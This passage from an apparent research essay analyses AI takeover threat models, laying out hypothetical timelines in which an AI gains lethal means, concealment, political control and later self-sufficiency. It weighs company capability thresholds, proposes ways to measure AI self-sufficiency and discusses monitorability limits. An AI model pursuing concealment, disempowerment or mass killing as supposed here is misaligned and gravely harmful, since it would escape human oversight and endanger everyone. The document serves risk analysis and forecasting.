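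On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model didn't meet the threshold. Its central estimate of the acceleration was 1.88, but thezvi objects that the estimate was 2 or more in 32 of the 100 times Anthropic refitted the data. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's overall progress.

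OpenAI, for its part, judged GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it had released to the public at its High level for AI self-improvement.

Some capabilities may not arrive twice as fast. METR's estimate is about well-specified tasks, and winning over a cabinet is not well specified. Power stations and robot factories also take time to build, however quickly software improves.

Suppose that research on lethal means, concealment and political control doubles in speed from year 1, while other research continues at the same pace. These three capabilities then arrive in years 1.5, 2 and 3, since each wait after year 1 is half as long. Pursuit and self-sufficiency, which need robots, still arrive in years 7 and 8. Mass killing becomes possible in year 2 and disempowerment with few deaths in year 3, but extermination stays in year 8. Faster research would then lengthen the period in which an AI could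 kill billions of people but couldn't yet exterminate humanity and survive.

An AI might instead become self-sufficient before it gained political control. This could happen if AIs used their research skills to design better robots and learn how to run chip factories, and if that sped up the physical work more than it sped up the pursuit of political control.

### Does anyone measure self-sufficiency?

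No company or institute appears to measure self-sufficiency, and reaching any of the thresholds above wouldn't show that an AI has it. An AI that replaced every researcher at Anthropic would still need people to supply the company's data centres with electricity. A test of whether an AI could copy itself onto rented servers wouldn't show self-sufficiency either, because people run those servers too.

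Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these newer models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives a score of 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a robotics benchmark, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, which is a big improvement in a few months. But the benchmark is a simulation, so it can't show whether a robot's hands would last for years in a mine. And designing an electronic device is much easier than making all its parts without human help.

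A more useful measure could begin with one data centre. Its owner could record how long it runs with nobody inside, much as Microsoft did with its undersea servers. Researchers could then count the essential workers, as Cotra wants, and find out which of their jobs machines could already do. Repeating this every year would show whether AIs were coming to depend on fewer people.

Nobody seems to publish a measure of the ability to pursue survivors either. Counting capable robots and finding out who controls their software would give some indication of it, and would also help estimate self-sufficiency.

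In the original example, the companies' measurements would be most informative about year 3, when mass killing becomes possible, and barely informative about year 8. A model could reach CB-2 and Critical while extermination was still years away. Conversely, an AI might become self-sufficient through ordinary automation without any developer announcing that the AI had crossed a threshold.

In late 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each successive threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they want the first threshold to prioritize monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. That would directly address concealment. They also suggest using perplexity, which measures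 how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity might track general ability quite well, but it can't determine the order in which the five capabilities arrive. If a company connected an existing model to a million new robots, self-sufficiency would come closer without any change in the model's perplexity.
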